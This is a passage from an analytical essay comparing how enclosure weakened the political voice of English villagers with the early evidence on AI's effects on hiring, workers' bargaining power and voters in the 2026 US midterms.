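According to Heldring and colleagues, less than 10 per cent of the population could vote, and about 85 per cent of elections were uncontested. The true share of voters was probably well below 10 per cent, since Murkens (2014), in *Unintended Democracy*, puts it at 5.2 per cent in 1715 and 3.2 per cent just before the Reform Act of 1832. Murkens's figures for the period after the Act imply that only about one adult man in ten could vote in 1831.

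Candidates sometimes competed for a seat even when the election never went to a poll. ECPPEC's *How contests came about*, from a research project on eighteenth-century elections, describes fierce private negotiations in places that avoided a poll. But these negotiations mainly involved candidates and wealthy patrons. Cottagers in a single parish could put little pressure on a county MP, who represented 387 parishes on average and seldom faced a poll.

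Voters had to declare their choice in public until 1872. A small farmer who owned his land could vote against the local landlord more safely than a tenant whom the landlord could evict. Enclosure could therefore weaken a man's political independence even if he kept his vote.

### Did selling a freehold cost people the vote?

A man could vote in county elections if he owned freehold property worth at least 40 shillings (£2) a year. Many small owners sold their land around the time of enclosure, and those whose remaining freehold was worth less than this lost their vote. If the buyer could already vote, the county had one fewer voter.

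Enclosure could also give people the vote. A man could vote in county elections if he owned freehold land worth 40 shillings a year. Enclosed pasture rented for about 25 shillings an acre in the 1790s, so a little over an acre and a half would have been enough. A cottager who received two acres in exchange for a common right might have gained a vote and then lost it by selling the plot to pay for the fencing.

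National figures don't show large numbers of freeholders losing the vote. The electorate of England and Wales grew from about 200,000 in 1689 to 366,000 just before the Reform Act, according to ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, and county electorates were among those most likely to grow. Voters became a smaller share of the population because England's population more than doubled in that time.

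These totals could still hide a loss of voters in enclosed villages if enough people elsewhere gained a vote. Historians could check by searching poll books, which recorded who voted and for whom, for the owners named in enclosure Awards. Even a large loss would have affected few farm labourers, since most owned no freehold to sell. Until 1832, copyholders, who held land under the custom of a manor, and many tenant farmers did not qualify to vote through their holdings.

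### Village courts, meetings, petitions and riots

Enclosure did more obvious damage to village self-government. In many open-field villages, a manor court appointed a jury of local people to enforce the rules on grazing and boundaries. In *Governing England through the Manor Courts, 1550-1850*, Waddell (2012) studied records from 113 manors, where juries of established tenants also dealt cheaply with crime, migration and trade. Such courts were still active in the eighteenth century.

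The village of Laxton in Nottinghamshire kept its open fields, and its jury still inspects them every autumn. According to the University of Nottingham's *The Court Leet and Common Land*, manor courts sat in many other Midland villages until enclosure ended the need for shared control of the land. A small farmer on the jury helped enforce rules that also bound his richer neighbours, as in the Raunds case over the village bull. After enclosure, each owner decided how to use his own fields.

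This was a loss of political voice caused directly by enclosure, but it fell mainly on people who already had some standing in the village. The juries consisted of established tenants, so a labourer who rented only a cottage or lodged with a farmer probably had little say in them.

The vestry, which ran poor relief, survived enclosure. It would have become less open to ordinary villagers if most of the rates came from fewer and larger farms. But ratepaying could become concentrated without an enclosure Act. Martel reports that four farmers paid 95 per cent of the poor rate at Timworth in Suffolk in 1786, when part of the parish was still in common fields.

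Villagers could still petition Parliament, but organising a petition was probably harder in a parish where most families depended on a few farmers for work. The Raunds petition came from cottagers and small owners, who had less reason to fear an employer than labourers who lived on wages alone did. Where cottagers and small owners sold up and left, a later petition would have had fewer independent supporters.

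Martel argues that poor people actively resisted enclosure, and that the absence of a revolution in eighteenth-century Britain doesn't show that they accepted it. Enclosure didn't end rural protest, since labourers in heavily enclosed districts still acted together in 1830. But they had little political voice if they had to break machines to be heard, and troops suppressed their riots.

### Weak voice before enclosure, or because of it?

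The evidence suggests that landless labourers already had little political voice before enclosure, and that this helped make enclosure possible. They could not vote, were not on the list of consents and, in many villages, had little say in the manor court. If they had been able to vote, MPs would have had a reason to demand better terms for people who used the commons by custom. This order of events is the reverse of the one in the warning about AI, in which people lose their economic independence first and then their political voice.

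The warning fits small owners better. Parliament weakened their power to veto enclosure before it passed enclosure Acts in large numbers, so their political loss also came first. Their weak position in Parliament then led to a further loss of influence in the village, because the Acts ended the shared control of farming in which they had taken part, and many sold the land that had made them independent.

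S. J. Thompson describes critics at the time who thought enclosure would harm the whole country. They praised the land laws of the Roman republic and argued that Britain's military strength depended on its yeomen, or small independent farmers. Supporters of enclosure replied that Rome was a poor guide for a country that also lived by manufacturing and trade. The critics were right that economic independence can support political independence, but their ideal citizen was a farmer with land, an ideal that most farm labourers already failed to meet.

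### The riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Parliament began to widen the vote within two years of the Swing riots. The Whigs, whose leaders favoured limited reform, formed a government in November 1830, the month the riots peaked. In March 1831 their reform bill passed a crucial vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then asked the king to call an election. It became in effect a referendum on reform, and the Whigs won a solid majority.

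Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots helped reformers win seats. For each of the 244 English constituencies, they counted the riots within 10 kilometres and the seats won by reformers (Whigs and Radicals). After allowing for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each extra riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points.

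Constituencies had an average of 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points in the reformers' share. Their average share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent, so the riots account for about a third of the rise by this estimate. Aidt and Franck say about half, which is more than their figures support.

Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large. One used the travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, to predict how many riots each constituency would have, since the riots spread along the main roads. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots. That makes it less likely that the riots simply happened in places that already supported reform.

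Saiegh (2024) disputes this account in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, arguing that the larger estimates come from ignoring that riots affected places differently and from assuming that every extra riot had the same effect. Saiegh argues that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution made voters support the Whigs.

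A second study, Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, also gives rural riots a smaller role. It examines how MPs voted in March 1831, when two more votes against the bill would have defeated it. Violent unrest in towns influenced their votes somewhat, but rural unrest did not. Petitions and peaceful campaigns mattered more than violence, and some MPs supported the bill because their counties would gain seats. These results don't contradict the election study, since riots could have frightened nearby voters without having swayed MPs a few weeks earlier. But they make it hard to argue that the labourers played more than a modest part in winning reform.

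Labourers also gained very little from the 1832 Reform Act, and farm labourers still had no vote. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. Large towns such as Manchester and Birmingham gained MPs. Many middle-class householders and some wealthier tenant farmers gained the vote, although Murkens points out that landlords could easily pressure tenants without secure leases. The Act also ended a broader franchise that had let poor ratepayers vote in about 37 towns.

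Murkens argues that the Act was meant to preserve the existing elite's rule by winning over the middle classes. Grey said his principle was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, instead see the Act as part of an effort to limit the Crown's power. They argue that these limits allowed the state to build up its powers of repression, and that large investments in policing followed almost immediately. If they are right, the reform made future riots easier to put down.

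### The Poor Law of 1834

The reformed Parliament brought in the workhouse rules of 1834. The royal commission on the Poor Laws had looked into 410 cases of the Swing riots, and it blamed low wages and unemployment in 300 of them and agitators or beer shops in the other 110. Whigs and Tories nevertheless agreed that relief needed reform, and the people who relied on relief most could not vote against either party.

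This case is better evidence than the enclosure Acts that a weak political voice could reduce farm labourers' incomes, because Parliament could cut their relief without losing their votes. It also shows that widening the vote does not necessarily help those it leaves out, since the new voters included many ratepayers, who stood to gain from lower spending on relief.

### The vote for farm labourers in 1884

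Most male farm labourers gained the vote in 1884, when Parliament extended the household franchise, introduced in towns in 1867, to the counties. The ballot was secret by then, so farmers could not check how their workers voted. Women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

Labourers in 1884 still depended on wages and mostly owned no land, yet they gained a formal political power that commoners had never had. This counts against the idea that enclosure permanently disempowered people, since people who lose their economic independence can still gain political influence later. But the change came more than a century after the first great burst of enclosure Acts, too late to help anyone who had lost a cow or free fuel in the 1770s.

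The way reform came about also makes it a less reassuring guide to a future in which people's work matters less. The reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 all followed agitation. By the 1860s, reformers were much better organised than the Swing rioters had been. A Reform League meeting in Hyde Park turned into a major clash with the police. In 1884, Radical and Liberal leaders encouraged protests to put pressure on their own Whig allies.

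The pattern extended beyond Britain. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 per cent higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. That would raise a 5 per cent chance of reform to about 8 per cent. Unrest therefore seems to have made reform more likely, but still far from certain.

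Elites also had reasons other than fear to share power. Aidt and Franck discuss theories in which rulers granted the vote in exchange for tax revenue, or because they benefited from winning over part of the working class. In nineteenth-century Britain, even people without a vote could offer work, taxes and military service, and they could disrupt the economy by refusing to work. A government that could manage without these contributions would have had less reason to give them the vote.

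## What is known so far about AI, bargaining power and political influence

In 2026 governments and most employers still need people's work and taxes, so current data can't show how they would behave if they didn't. But the data can show whether workers have begun to find it harder to refuse bad terms while their pay holds up, as is claimed to have happened during enclosure. So far there are clear signs of weaker hiring, especially of young people, but much less evidence about bargaining. Voters have, if anything, begun to pay more attention to AI.

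### Young workers' jobs and pay

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. It compares occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with less exposed ones.

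They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the gap among young people came from employers hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people, and was flat or rising where it mostly helps people do their work.

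The study found no similar change in base pay. Employers adjusted how many people they employed, not the basic wage or salary.

Steady base pay in payroll records does not rule out a fall in young people's earnings, because the records cover only people who have jobs. If a firm stops hiring beginners, whom it would have paid least, its average pay can stay level or rise while young people as a group earn less. Base pay also leaves out bonuses.

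The employment gap has been growing. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article about the research, gives a figure of about 15 per cent for July 2025 on the same measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16 per cent in the November 2025 version of the paper, but they had adjusted that figure for changes at individual firms, so it isn't directly comparable with the new 19 per cent.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies, and when they allow for remote work and for how strongly higher interest rates affected each occupation. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers therefore call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

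Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable rise in unemployment. They used a government household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

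Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that computer science graduates fared much worse, facing a job market as hard as that of a major recession. These findings can all be true because Fairlie and Wu averaged over graduates in every subject, and a programmer who takes a job in a shop counts as employed despite having lost a good option.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

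In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put the actual number at about 31.9 million, a shortfall of between 4 and 5 per cent. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off", because employers never hired them.

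White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs are growth that was expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend but did not happen, so this part of the estimate depends on whether that trend would have continued.

Job advertisements give some reason to suspect that AI is reducing entry-level hiring. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in industries where AI use is widespread was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the wider economy, the share hardly changed.

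The researchers mention two other causes. Higher interest rates made expansion more expensive, and many companies had hired far more people during the pandemic than they later needed. The Stanford team found that interest rates did not explain the gap among young workers, but this does not establish what caused a shortfall among white-collar workers of every age.

### Why steady pay doesn't settle the question

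Suppose an experienced analyst keeps her job and salary, but only two other firms would interview her now, whereas five might have done so two years ago. If she lost her job, she would probably spend longer out of work, so she might hesitate to refuse extra hours. Her pay could also suffer later if workers bargain mainly with other job offers, as Jäger and colleagues suggested from their Austrian evidence.

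Falling hiring with steady pay therefore fits the claim that bargaining power weakens before wages fall. But the same pattern could appear in an ordinary slowdown without AI, because employers are usually reluctant to cut the basic pay of existing staff and find it easier to leave vacancies unfilled. The payroll records also show no comparable employment gap for experienced workers, so the analyst's options may not have shrunk at all.

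The sequence in which bargaining power weakens before wages fall fails in a different way for young people who can't get a first job in their field. They lose income and bargaining power at the same time. Their position is closer to that of southern farm labourers after 1815, whose day wage could buy more than before but who lost weeks of work in winter. At best, the sequence describes people who already have a job.

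### Are workers finding it harder to leave?

How often people change jobs is a more direct sign of bargaining power, because someone who can easily move has less reason to accept bad terms. LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (January 2026) reported that job changes had fallen to their lowest level in a decade. Hiring was about 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. American professional and business services had about 1.6 openings for every 100 employees, which Quartz described as the lowest rate in more than a decade apart from the worst of 2020.

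With so few openings, people are more likely to be staying in their jobs for lack of offers than because they are happy there. It is harder to attribute the lack of offers to AI. LinkedIn blamed the after-effects of the pandemic, interest rates and economic uncertainty, and dated these problems from 2022. By late September, Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence that the American labour market's recovery had regained momentum. If job-changing recovers everywhere except in occupations exposed to AI, that would be much better evidence that AI is responsible than a low national figure.

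The pay rise people get by changing jobs would be another useful measure, since it shows what a credible threat to leave is worth. Strikes are harder to interpret, because workers may strike less when they fear losing their jobs or when employers have already offered good terms. Neither measure shows whether the employer could have automated the work.

*Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that tech workers had enormous leverage only a few years ago and have since lost much of it, especially because of AI. This is an informed opinion, but the industry also went through a hiring boom and a wave of layoffs in those years, and either could explain the change.

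AI can weaken workers' bargaining power without replacing them. Garrison Lovely's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026) describes allegations that Amazon used software to monitor its workers and stifle organising. A packer told reporters that managers "know every move you make". Lovely also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40 per cent of large employers planned to reduce their workforce through automation by 2030. Workers who know of such plans might ask for smaller raises, but a survey of employers' plans can't show whether they do.

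The best evidence on that point is still Leduc and Liu's comparison of American industries, but it concerns cheaper computing equipment rather than AI, and pay fell along with bargaining power. If AI has the same effect, wages may not stay healthy long enough to hide the loss of bargaining power.

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank that studies pay and unions, argues that blaming technology for unemployment and inequality distracts from the root cause, employers' excessive power. On this view, weak unions and a thin safety net had left workers exposed before AI, which gives employers another way to use their existing advantage. Enclosure offers some support for this, because labourers with no legal claim to the common were in a weak position before any Act enclosed their parish.

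### How much work an employer could hand to AI

The threat to replace people depends on what AI can do, which has changed faster than the employment figures. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

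A client can gain from using AI even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose having an AI attempt a project and checking the result costs $100. If the work is good enough, the client saves a freelancer's fee. If not, the client hires the freelancer anyway and has wasted $100.

If trying AI costs $100 and the success rate is 2.5 per cent, trying it first makes sense only when the freelancer charges more than $4,000 ($100 ÷ 0.025). At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the threshold drops to about $242. These costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that success doesn't depend on price and that the client can recognise bad work. But it shows how an unreliable system can become a serious competitor for most ordinary projects.

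Freelancers would keep some leverage on the projects where AI had failed, because the client would have no cheap alternative. But more freelancers would be competing for fewer projects. The average also doesn't show differences between kinds of work. If AI can do nearly all of one kind and almost none of another, people who do the first have little bargaining power left, while people who do the second are barely affected.

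A permanent employee is usually harder to replace than a freelancer, who works from a brief and delivers a finished product. Much of an employee's value comes from knowing what needs doing and whom to ask. The index also covers only remote work, so it provides little evidence about nursing or construction.

The payroll study ends in June 2026, five months before Anthropic published this result. Firms also take time to reorganise around a new tool. The employment figures therefore reflect what employers did with weaker systems and could understate how much workers' position has already changed.

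### Proposals to rebuild leverage

One way to strengthen workers' bargaining power is to ensure that other employers want to hire them. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown quote him saying that "tighter job markets give workers options". He would use some of the revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

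The Austrian evidence gives this idea some support, since it suggests that a second job offer may help a worker more in a negotiation than higher state benefits would. Benefits still matter to someone who has no offer. The Economic Policy Institute is publishing a joint series with the research arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The series includes a brief on unemployment insurance and one on unions, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

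Some unions already try to limit how employers use AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage* gives the example of National Nurses United, which in 2024 opposed "unproven or unsafe AI in clinical settings". The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, demanded that newsrooms not use AI to write and publish work without human oversight. Such a demand protects jobs only if employers accept it in a contract. It then works much like the job security laws that Estlund considers, because it makes replacing people harder or more expensive.

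A contract at one company doesn't bind its competitors. If a newspaper agrees to keep its writers and a rival replaces its own with AI, the rival can charge less and take the newspaper's readers. Sectoral bargaining sets terms for a whole industry, so competing firms face the same limits. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that without sectoral bargaining, high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers.

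The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs most private-sector bargaining and largely prevents states from setting their own rules. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026), Patrick Oakford wants Congress to let states set their own rules for bargaining over AI with several employers at once. Oakford also supports industry standard boards, which set minimum conditions across an industry.

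In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competitive pressure drives gradual disempowerment. Sectoral bargaining would weaken that pressure, but only among the firms an agreement covers. Customers could still turn to a foreign company or to a new AI firm that employs almost nobody. Sectoral bargaining could also make it harder for young people to find work if existing workers used their leverage to protect their own jobs and employers responded by hiring fewer beginners.

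Other proposals focus on the firm or the community. IPPR, a British think tank, wants workers to have power over how their employer adopts AI because, it argues, AI could improve, degrade or replace their work depending on how the firm uses it. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* calls for money and organisers so that worker and community groups can take part where the key decisions happen.

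People could also bargain collectively over data, since, as Kasy pointed out, one person's refusal to provide it makes almost no difference. A union might, for example, make a company pay before recording its members' work to train an AI system. But the union would need to include most people who could supply similar data, or the company could record someone else. And once a model has been trained to do the job, withholding new data may give workers little leverage. An agreement would therefore be worth most before training, but workers may not yet realise what their data is worth.

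Sectoral bargaining and public job creation need new laws or public money, so workers can win them only if they still have political influence.

### Voters and AI in the 2026 midterms

American voters could use that influence in the congressional elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

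Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that wanted stronger safety rules did well. This is some evidence that AI companies could not simply buy the result, but it is not conclusive, because the election was so one-sided that a group's success depended partly on which party's candidates it had backed. Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

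Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors worried that the Democrats' victory might slow the construction of data centres, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026). Investors were also worried about financing and about returns on AI spending.

Unlike most of the cottagers of Raunds, Americans who feared for their jobs could vote against a candidate who ignored them. Their economic worry brought an issue into politics before most people had lost any pay, which is the opposite of what the third step in the enclosure sequence would predict.

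The election did not by itself change any law. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. A better test of voters' influence will be whether Congress passes rules the industry opposes and the government enforces them.

The midterms also cannot test the longer-term argument, because the American government still depends on people for taxes, administration and security. They show that voters matter while that dependence lasts.

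*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024. About 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost. The ads were not enough to win them the election, though the Republicans might have done worse without them. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the 220 videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by mid-October did not disclose their use of AI.

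### Which signs of disempowerment anyone is measuring

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for detecting a loss of human influence before it becomes obvious. The table compares the main ones with the information now available.

| What they would measure | What is available |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | National accounts record it |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | National accounts count AI equipment as capital, so this share is not visible |
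| Major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and spending by AI without supervision | Surveys of whether firms use AI don't show who decides |
| How wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people | Company values per employee give a rough idea |
| How much widely consumed content people made, rather than AI | Counts of political ads cover one small part |
| How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | Surveys can measure how common they are more easily than how deep |
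| The complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them | Researchers can measure it from published laws, which may also grow complex for other reasons |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Official disclosures and press reports give a partial picture |
| Whether voting and other democratic methods still affect what governments do | Elections and later legislation give occasional evidence |

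Company value per employee is a rough measure that can mislead. Lovely reports that the most valuable companies of recent decades were worth between $3.5 million and $30 million per employee. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is worth more than $100 million per employee, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth between $140 million and $167 million. These companies create a great deal of wealth with few workers, but the figures also rise and fall with investors' expectations, and they don't measure how much influence anyone has lost.

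Jobs receive much closer attention. The Stanford researchers and ADP have built a live dashboard of entry-level employment (Lichtenberg 2026, *'It's not going away'*), which should show fairly quickly whether the gap for young workers keeps widening. It can't show whether people who still have jobs have become more afraid of losing them.

None of the indicators in the table measures bargaining power directly, but researchers could do so by drawing on Schor and Bowles's work on the cost of job loss. They could estimate how long people in each occupation stay out of work after losing a job, what benefits they receive and how much their next job pays. If the cost of job loss rose faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others while pay in both kept pace, that would be much stronger evidence for the claimed sequence than a fall in hiring.
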